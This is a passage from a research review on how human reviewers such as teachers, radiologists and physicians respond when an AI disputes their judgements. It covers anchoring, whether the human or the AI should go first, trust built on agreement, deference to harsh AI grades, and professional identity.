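|---|---|---|---|
| Her assessment is public | She resists more | She may resist more | No difference |
| A colleague made the assessment | She resists little | She resists if she shares the colleague's view | She resists as much as for an equally reliable judgement of her own |
| The AI agrees with her | She has no discomfort to reduce | She gives its support too much weight | She gives its support the weight it deserves |
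| She learns that the AI is usually right | She feels more pressure to change her mark or find fault with the AI | She still leans towards her own view | She gives way more often |

Part of the resistance is probably reasonable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting its answer by about 42%. People should give way less often when they are more confident, as long as they are also more likely to be right.

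But it can't explain why Soll and Mannes's participants averaged other people's estimates more readily than they averaged advice with their own estimates. Confirmation bias, cognitive dissonance or overrating themselves could explain the difference. In real reviews, an objection can also threaten a reviewer's sense of herself as an expert.

Neither the pathology study nor the self-diagnosis experiment measured discomfort, so they can't show that dissonance was at work. The longer decision times after contradiction aren't clear evidence of it either, since calmly comparing two diagnoses also takes time. Researchers could test for dissonance better by asking reviewers how uncomfortable they felt just after an objection and again after their final decision. If dissonance is at work, discomfort should rise and then fall, including among those who kept their assessment by dismissing the AI. Researchers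 could also have some reviewers respond to objections to a colleague's marks. If they defended those marks as strongly as other reviewers defended their own, personal commitment would be a poor explanation.

Reviewers may also stick with a decision because reopening a finished job takes effort. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this as one reason the veterinary radiologists who had already diagnosed an X-ray rarely changed their answers. These radiologists often spent little time on the AI's findings. A referee might leave a finished report alone for the same reason, even with nothing to defend.

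### Whether the human or the AI should go first

If objections to a finished assessment have little effect, a school or hospital might prefer to show the reviewer the AI's view at the start. She then has no earlier judgment to defend. But she may anchor on the AI's view and adjust too little from it, so that her assessment repeats the AI's mistakes.

The study by Fogliato and colleagues shows the advantages and disadvantages of each order. The accuracy figures below are for the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference diagnosis was most reliable.

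| Measure | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding that the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |

Showing radiologists the AI's output first raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong. On these figures, that order gives more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This calculation is rough because the differences are small relative to their margins of error, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's flags, perhaps because they examined those findings more carefully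 themselves.

The last row of the table supports showing the AI's findings first. Radiologists who saw them from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they took the disagreement more seriously. For urgent findings, the rates were 22% for those who saw the AI's findings first and 9% for those who judged first, though these estimates are very uncertain. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first didn't noticeably slow radiologists down.

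*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects in an experiment where members of the public, rather than experts, judged guilt. The 150 participants were given three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. Half gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

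On the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of participants who gave their verdict before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. On the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its answer first got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

However, judging first gave people little protection once the AI had disputed their verdict. Of the 74 people who did so, 49 were right about the third case beforehand, but only 32 were still right when they confirmed or changed the AI's answer. Only ten ended up with the AI's wrong verdict, while another 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. The AI-first group did about as badly when responding to the AI, with 26 of 76 right. Recording the first judgements was still useful, because it showed that many of these people had been right before the AI disagreed with them. In a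 second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, seeing a wrong AI verdict first again shifted people's own judgements towards it.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, in which people were most accurate when they made one judgement before seeing the algorithm's estimate and another after. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, people who judged first followed the AI's errors less often. Both results favour judging first, but an earlier study of predictions by Fogliato and two other colleagues found no difference between the orders.

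Advice can also arrive too late outside professional work. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they read the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones.

Public bodies often show officials the algorithm's assessment before they make their own. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and they confirm or modify its rating without first recording their own. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. As in other AI-first designs, we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the officials were anchored by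 the system's rating or would have given the same ratings anyway.

More time may reduce anchoring. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists spent less time on images that an AI had marked green, even though they knew it checked for only a few signs of disease. The researchers considered hiding the AI's assessment until the doctor had made their own, asking for a written justification, and asking the doctor to consider the opposite conclusion.

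If the AI is meant to catch the teacher's mistakes, marking first has the clearer advantage, because the AI can't have influenced her mark. But the school would get little from the disputes if she only glanced at each note. She could record a provisional mark, read the AI's objection before returning the essay, and write a sentence about the disputed passage before confirming or changing the mark. Keeping the mark provisional would leave her less to undo, and writing the sentence would give her a reason to reread the passage, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

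## How competent the reviewer takes the AI to be

Whether a teacher rereads a disputed passage or only glances at the AI's note depends partly on how good a marker she thinks the AI is. She will rarely have figures on its accuracy, but she will know how often it has agreed with her, and people tend to judge accuracy by agreement. So an AI needs credibility to win a dispute but loses some each time it disagrees, as in the Michigan experiment, where people found an AI more machine-like when it disagreed with them.

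### Agreement as a gauge of accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, separated the effect of agreement from the effect of accuracy. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 30 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. Each participant worked with one of three models, which gave the most common human answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these 20 cases. All three models were right in 14 of the 20, but nobody told the participants this.

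In the last ten cases, which people found harder, the three models made identical predictions. Participants whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

Someone who is usually right can reasonably judge an adviser by how often they agree. Suppose a teacher makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a paragraph is "developed", and is right 80% of the time. If her errors and the AI's are independent, she will agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 74% of paragraphs, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 56%, so she can learn something about an AI's accuracy by counting agreements. If she were right only half the time, she couldn't, because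 every AI would agree with her on half the paragraphs.

A single dispute should lower the reviewer's opinion of the AI by an amount that depends on how sure she is. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be the 90% marker or the 60% marker.

| How sure she is of her own answer | Chance that the AI is the good marker, after a dispute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 95% | 25% |

If the teacher is 80% confident in their own assessment, an agreement would raise the chance that the AI is competent from 50% to only 57%, so the AI would need nearly two agreements to recover from one dispute. Recovery is difficult if the AI sends a note only when it objects, unless the teacher remembers to count its silence as agreement.

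She can also mistakenly count the same disagreement twice. Before the dispute, she expects the AI to be right 75% of the time, the average of 90% and 60%. If she is 80% confident in her own answer, she should give the AI a 43% chance of being right in this dispute. But if she first lowers her estimate of its accuracy to 71% because it disagreed, and then uses that figure to judge the objection, she arrives at 38%. She should start using the 71% only with the next paragraph she reviews.

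Agreement misleads most when the reviewer and the AI share errors. Suppose the teacher gets 20 of 100 paragraphs wrong. One AI makes exactly the same 20 mistakes, so it always agrees with her and can never correct her. Another also makes 20 mistakes, but on different paragraphs, so it agrees with her on only 60 and could correct all 20 of her errors. The two are equally accurate, yet a teacher who judges them by agreement will think the first is perfect and the second is poor. Lu and Yin warn of this risk and of overconfidence. A teacher who believes she is always right will treat the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy, and will estimate that an AI that is right 90% of the time is right only 74% of the time.

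People's reliance on a model also depends on how confident they were in the answers it agreed or disagreed with, not just on how often it agreed. Lu and Yin varied this confidence in a third experiment with 402 participants. People relied on the model less after it disputed answers they were confident in, if they had also been confident in the answers it agreed with. If it had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about, such disputes made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they know little about a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. The result is tentative because Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the agreement rates comparable.

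### What feedback changes

A single accuracy figure may be enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. In the second of Lu and Yin's experiments, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, those told 80% relied on their model more than those told 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable effect. People may even rely more on an accurate model if it has often disagreed with them, since they can infer that the mistakes were their own. The data leaned slightly that way, but the difference was not significant.

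Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did the opposite, varying the AI's accuracy while holding agreement constant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. It was right in all four for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disputed the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

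| Participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Chatbot won the dispute if right four times before | If wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people were not given the correct answers, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. People did notice some of its errors. In the earlier conversations they were less likely to accept a false claim than a true one, and those with the unreliable chatbot later said it had been wrong more often. But they still relied on it in the last dispute.

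These experiments also suggest that a fluent chatbot loses less credibility by disagreeing than a model that gives only a verdict, even when the chatbot is wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's influence did not generally decline from one conversation to the next, although it disputed half of the early answers. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line statement of the AI's answer, the AI won 17% of the final disputes over confident, correct answers, compared with 42% after a conversation.

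Feedback is easiest to give when a dispute can be checked, which is also when reviewers need it least. For disputes that are a matter of judgement, a school could have a panel mark a sample of the disputed paragraphs and tell teachers how often the panel sided with the AI.

Asking the teacher to report the AI's mistakes may lower the teacher's opinion of the AI. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who corrected a system thought it less accurate than people who did not, regardless of how its actual performance had changed. A teacher who reports every bad objection could therefore miss a real improvement.

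### High expectations and visible errors

Two older findings about algorithms seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They called this algorithm aversion, a term also used more broadly for reluctance to use algorithmic advice. People seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen any errors gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation.

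The findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and are then disappointed. The studies also measured different things, since people in one chose a forecaster and people in the other decided how far to move towards a number. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to what happens in a dispute.

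Jones and colleagues saw a similar pattern with chatbots. Participants' trust was high in the first conversation and fell when they learned of errors, but there was only weak evidence that a good record raised it. In the last experiment, either an AI chatbot or another participant gave the advice, and everyone saw the correct answers. Participants sided with the chatbot in 83% of first disputes and with the human adviser in 50%. By the final dispute, they sided with a chatbot 90% of the time if its record was perfect, but 55% if it had been right only half the time. A human adviser's record made little difference, with 51% siding with an adviser who had a perfect record and 45% with one who had been right half the time.

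The comparison does not isolate people's attitudes to machines. Participants were not told what kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with a chatbot guessed correctly. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', and the human advisers often had to defend answers they had not chosen themselves. Still, a record of errors counted against the chatbot, and a teacher who has caught her AI making two foolish objections may likewise read its third less patiently than she would a colleague's.

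### Harsh grades from an AI

Reviewers can also get an impression of competence from the verdict itself. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's work in a subject they taught, along with a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade.

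The researchers randomly varied whether they told teachers that a grade came from a human colleague or an AI grader, and whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. The pupil had four parts right and deserved an 8 in the harsh version, but deserved a 2 in the lenient version (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

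When the grade was too harsh, teachers left it 22% further from the fair grade under the AI label than under the human label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. If teachers left a colleague's harsh grade 1 mark short of the fair grade on average, they would leave the AI's 1.22 marks short. The extra 0.22 marks is a small loss for one pupil, but an AI that marks harshly could affect many pupils.

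The researchers think teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence, as Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers rated the supposed grader on ability, understanding of the subject, fairness, good intentions and responsibility. In the harsh version, higher ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI lower on all five measures and corrected its grade.

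This is plausible but not established. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not teachers' opinions of the grader, and a teacher who left the harsh grade alone may have rated the AI as competent in order to make sense of her own decision. No group saw the grade without a label, so the study cannot show whether teachers deferred to the strict AI or were especially ready to overrule a strict colleague. Perhaps they assumed that the colleague was in a bad mood or disliked the pupil, which they would not assume about a machine.

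Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. Monash Business School says one might expect these people to be the most critical users. But familiarity with AI may also give people a higher opinion of it, which may be right about most systems but wrong about this grade. Humanities teachers deferred slightly more than maths and science teachers, according to Dolan. The researchers suggest that AI advice may carry more weight where criteria are subjective, although the checklist left little room for interpretation in any subject. Each of the four versions had only about 335 teachers, so comparisons between smaller groups are less certain than the main result.

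These teachers were correcting a grade they had not given themselves. The study's registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes the source of the grade as a "first grader" whose marking the teacher reviews. The AI did not contradict a judgement the teachers had already made, and they could accept its error by leaving the 5 in place. A teacher who has already given an essay a 12 would have to change her mark to give in to the AI.

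Still, in a dispute, an AI that tells the reviewer the essay deserves a 10 might seem more rigorous to her than one that argues for a 14. But it would also be telling her that she had been soft, which she may find harder to accept than being told she had been strict. The Greek experiment gives a reason to expect that she would see the harsher AI as more rigorous, but it provides no evidence about which criticism she would find harder to accept.

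### Confident accusations

A lie-detection experiment shows that severity does not always make an AI seem competent. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Beside each of ten accounts, participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts matched those rates.

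When the AI called an account a lie, participants' verdicts were an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it called an account true, their verdicts were only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap between their verdict and an accusation grew as the AI became more confident. Participants with the less accurate AI differed from its accusations by about 22 points, compared with 17 for the others, so they took some notice of its stated accuracy.

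The researchers offer several explanations. People are usually no better than guessing at spotting lies, but participants may have overestimated their ability and so seen a confident AI as overconfident. Those who thought they had done better than the AI departed further from its verdicts. According to truth-default theory, people tend to assume that others are honest unless they have a reason for suspicion, and the AI gave none. Falsely accusing someone of lying also has social consequences, so participants may have felt more comfortable with a moderate verdict.

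Part of the effect of confidence may come from the scale. Suppose a participant answers −20 when the AI says −45, and 0 when it says −5. She follows the confident accusation further, but ends up 25 points from it and only 5 points from the hesitant one. The contrast between accusations and favourable verdicts is better evidence, because the gap did not grow with confidence when the AI called an account true. But people who believe most accounts would answer far from a confident accusation even if they never saw the AI's verdict. A group that judged the accounts without the AI would have shown how much of the gap came from rejecting the AI and how much from a general tendency to believe people.

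Participants gave up much of the benefit of an accurate AI. Loconte and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen true account would get a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The figure was 90% for the accurate AI and 76% for the participants who saw its verdicts. With the poor AI, it was 54% for the AI and 57% for the participants, too close to tell apart.

The Greek teachers let a harsh AI grade stand, while these participants resisted a harsh AI verdict. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. The teachers began with the grade already in place, while the participants' slider started in the middle, so they had to move it to call somebody a liar. Accusing someone of lying is also a judgement of their character, whereas a low grade is a routine disappointment. If this second difference is the reason, a referee might readily accept an AI's view that a paper's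 statistics are weak but resist its view that the authors invented their data. Neither experiment tested how reviewers respond to an AI when they have already made a decision.

### Distrust in words and in practice

Many of the Greek teachers said they did not trust AI. Megalokonomou told Dolan that the teachers rated it less fair, less competent and less accountable than a human colleague, and that most did not want to use it for grading. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent. Both can be true only if the low ratings applied mainly to the lenient version, or if teachers' opinion of AI in general differed from their opinion of the one they worked with.

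The investment experiments by Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, are closer to a dispute. Participants studied information about an investment and made a judgement. The researchers then randomly gave them advice from either a human or an AI and let them revise their judgement. Participants did this several times and won or lost real money. They preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them about as much.

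Those who did not trust AI at all had strongly preferred human advice beforehand, but HeadTopics reports that even they took the AI's advice into account. Someone who would rather ask a human may still think that an AI's figure already on the screen contains information, and she would be right to use it if the AI is any good. The near-equal influence is therefore not evidence of error by itself. It would be an error if the AI's advice was worse, or if people believed they had ignored it.

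A school that wants to predict how its teachers will handle disputes with an AI may do better to ask a narrower question than whether they trust AI, such as whether it marks this kind of essay more accurately than they do. In the lie-detection experiment, people's answers to a similar question had a correlation of only 0.34 with how far they departed from the AI's verdicts. They also answered after the task, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

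## The reviewer's own expertise and professional identity

A reviewer's skill, confidence and professional identity affect a dispute with an AI in different ways, though people tend to call all three "expertise". Suppose a teacher with twenty years' experience gives an essay a mark of 12 and keeps it after an AI argues for 14. She may be a better marker than the AI, or she may only believe she is. She may also know roughly how good she is but feel that someone whose job is judging essays shouldn't take correction from a machine.

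### Skill, confidence and identity

A reviewer's skill, meaning how often she is right, determines how often she should give way to the AI. Suppose the teacher judges whether paragraphs are "developed" and is right 70% of the time, while the AI is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right 71% of the time. A more skilled teacher should keep her answer more often, and she should also be better at telling which objections to reject.

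Confidence is how often a reviewer thinks she is right. If the same teacher overestimates her accuracy at 90%, she will calculate that the AI has only a 39% chance of being right in a dispute, and she will reject good objections along with bad ones. She may become less confident if someone shows her how often she is wrong.

A professional identity is a person's sense of who she is in her work. If a dispute with an AI threatens that identity, a reviewer's resistance should depend on what conceding would mean for her. A history teacher might readily correct the date she gave for the Suez Canal but defend her assessment of an essay's argument as "limited", because she sees judging arguments as what makes her a history teacher. She might also accept an objection from a colleague that she would reject from an AI. Evidence that the AI marks better than teachers do should reassure a teacher who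 only doubts its ability, but it could make one who feels threatened more defensive.

Most research compares groups, such as professors and trainees, who differ in skill, confidence and identity. If the senior group defers to the AI less often, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Professors and residents

In the middle-ear study, Yi and colleagues reported separate results for three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents (doctors training in a specialty). The last row of the table follows from the published totals and the five images the AI misread.

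| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's diagnosis | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Disputes with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
| Right in disputes overall | 59 | 166 | 187 |
| Would have been right by always accepting | 61–62 | 162–168 | 213–219 |

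Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis least often, but senior residents accepted it slightly more often than junior residents, so acceptance didn't fall steadily with seniority. Professors also had the best reason to reject the AI's diagnosis, because it was right in about 81% of its disputes with them, compared with at least 90% of its disputes with junior residents.

The least experienced group, the junior residents, would have benefited most from accepting the AI's diagnoses more often. They rejected a smaller share of them than the professors did, but lost at least 26 correct answers by doing so. The professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis, but they would have gained only two or three correct diagnoses by accepting every time.

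Twenty-six cases can't support much more than this. The professors' true success rate when rejecting the AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, even if the cases were independent. They weren't, because three people produced them all from the same 100 images. Two professors might have rejected the AI five times each and the third 16 times, in which case the 66% would mostly reflect one person's habits. The professors' 11 of 26 is also indistinguishable from the senior residents' 14 of 30. The junior residents' 8 of 48 is noticeably lower, which fits the idea that less skilled doctors are worse at choosing when to reject the AI.

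Yi and colleagues suggest that the AI may have misled some professors into seeing disease in ears they had first diagnosed correctly. Their totals provide little support for this. Professors changed 15 correct diagnoses to wrong ones between the two readings, but the AI had contradicted at most two of the 15. The rest look like ordinary inconsistency, which is also the main reason the professors ended up less accurate than the senior residents.

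Nobody asked the doctors how confident they were or how they felt about the AI's diagnoses. The professors' lower acceptance rate is consistent with their greater skill, but confidence or pride could also explain it.

### Experience and discounted advice

In an experiment by Logg et al. (2019), experienced people's resistance to advice made them less accurate. The experiment compared 70 national-security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. They then saw advice, supposedly from either a person or an algorithm, and could revise their answers.

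In a forecasting study by Logg et al., members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person, while professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from a person, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg et al. also cite an earlier study in which attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about likely jury verdicts.

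The professionals' resistance wasn't specific to machines, so a threat from AI probably doesn't explain it. Overconfidence fits better, though the researchers didn't report the professionals' confidence. It is also unclear how skilled the professionals were. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the public. Three events are also too few to judge accuracy reliably. The advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came three days before the deadline, so a forecaster who ignored that advice could easily have done better.

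People favour their own judgement even before they have formed one. In another of the researchers' experiments, 403 people who had not yet seen the problem chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The share who chose the algorithm's estimate was 88% when the alternative was another participant's and 66% when it was their own. People were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's, but most confident in the algorithm's.

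Professional training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers analysed rounds in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

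When the AI was wrong, cadets switched an estimated 8% of their answers to its recommendation, compared with 18% for the public. These estimates were adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and accuracy in five practice rounds. The cadets had been right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, little better than guessing. Accuracy in practice didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which suggests that the cadets' advantage didn't come only from skill at identifying aircraft. But five rounds are too few to measure skill well, and the public took part in 2022, when people had less experience of AI, three years before the cadets did.

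The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted participants as following the advice only if they switched to it. The totals behind the percentages, 516 and 1,592, are close to the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so the "rejections" seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than the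 public does, but not that the two groups are equally reluctant to accept good advice.

### Doctors who trusted a wrong classification

Experienced people don't always resist the AI's judgments. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers with postgraduate qualifications were among those who deferred most to the AI's harsh grades. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found similar deference in two experiments with 223 physicians, even though the physicians could see the evidence against the AI.

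Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group from 0 to 100.

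| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with about 14 in the second, only because more of them had received the drug, so the classification would look correct. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but only about three "high sensitivity" patients went untreated.

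A reviewer who checks the statistics only in papers that an AI has flagged as weak will find more errors in those papers than in the others, even if the flags are random.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. Medical training evidently didn't prevent it, but physicians could use little of that training in the experiment, because they knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the classification and the outcome. They had to draw conclusions from a series of results, and doctors may be no better at that than other educated people. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable didn't follow it noticeably more when deciding whom to treat.

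The doctors in these experiments also saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, so the results show that doctors can fail to correct an AI when the evidence is against it, but not that they give way when it disputes their diagnosis. The doctors were recruited through an online survey site, reported their own profession, and had no reputation to protect in front of colleagues.

### When AI threatens a professional's identity

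Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, asked 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians about identity threats from AI. An identity threat is an experience that someone sees as potentially harmful to how she defines or values herself. The researchers distinguished two threats to doctors' professional identity. A threat to recognition concerns their status as experts, and a threat to capabilities concerns their control over their work and their role in caring for patients. The researchers also measured "self-threat", a more personal feeling that using the system would make someone less competent or worthwhile.

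Participants read about a fictitious AI system called Sherlock that recommended treatments and agreed with leading cancer specialists 90% of the time. They then rated statements such as "I fear that when using the system, physicians may lose their expert status" and "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions".

People who saw a greater threat to doctors' capabilities were more resistant to Sherlock. Fear of losing recognition was related to resistance mainly through self-threat, meaning that doctors who worried about status tended to feel personally diminished, and people who felt diminished tended to be more resistant. The abstract calls the relationship between self-threat and resistance negative, but the correlation in the results is positive (0.49).

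*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* found that the students felt more threatened than the experienced physicians. The students' resistance averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.1 for the physicians. The researchers had reasoned that experienced doctors believe they have skills no AI can replace, while students have yet to develop such skills. If so, a review process should not assume that pride is mainly a problem among senior staff. A newly qualified teacher may be more hurt by an AI's objection than a head of department would be.

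The physicians and students were asked about an imaginary system and never faced a dispute. Some of the statements also overlap. Someone who fears that doctors will have less control over medical decisions probably won't want Sherlock to change how she makes them, so part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice. And people who already dislike AI may be more likely to call it threatening. The survey, from 2017 to 2019, found that many doctors and students felt threatened by AI, but it didn't test whether that feeling would make them reject a correct diagnosis.

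*Radiologists' Usage of Diagnostic AI Systems* (2022), by the same researchers, comes closer to real disputes. It is a case study of how radiologists at a university hospital made sense of a stroke-diagnosis AI system's assessments when these confirmed or contradicted their own. The paper calls the processes sensedemanding, sensegiving and sensebreaking. In research on organisations, these terms broadly mean seeking information to resolve uncertainty, offering an interpretation of events, and breaking down an interpretation people take for granted.

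In a case study at one hospital, how radiologists responded when the software contradicted them depended partly on their diagnostic self-efficacy, meaning their belief in their ability to diagnose. One radiologist might therefore re-examine the scan to find what she had missed, while an equally skilled colleague might look for the flaw that caused the software's error. Disputes can also change a radiologist's self-efficacy, so a run of them may affect how she handles the next one. A study of one hospital can suggest these patterns but can't establish how common they are.

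### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed a broader theory of how identity affects people's use of evidence. In identity-protective cognition, people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with a group they belong to. A single voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but she may lose friends if they disagree with it. So it can be in her interest to interpret the evidence as her friends do, even if she doesn't realise she is doing so.

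In their best-known experiment, published in 2017, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave Americans a table of results for a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. People with better numerical skills were less likely to make this mistake. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In this version, people with strong numerical skills did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people used their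 skill selectively, to find faults in unwelcome results.

If professional reviewers use their skill to defend their existing judgments, the best ones could be the hardest to correct, because they would be the most able to argue against a good objection. But the evidence that skill increases motivated reasoning is disputed. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

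The role of identity is also hard to prove. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argue that people with different political loyalties usually have different prior beliefs too. Someone who has read many convincing articles against gun control has a reason to check a surprising result more carefully, even if she doesn't care what her friends think. Experimenters can't randomly assign people's politics, so they struggle to separate loyalty from prior belief. The same problem arises when a teacher looks harder for faults in an objection than in a compliment.

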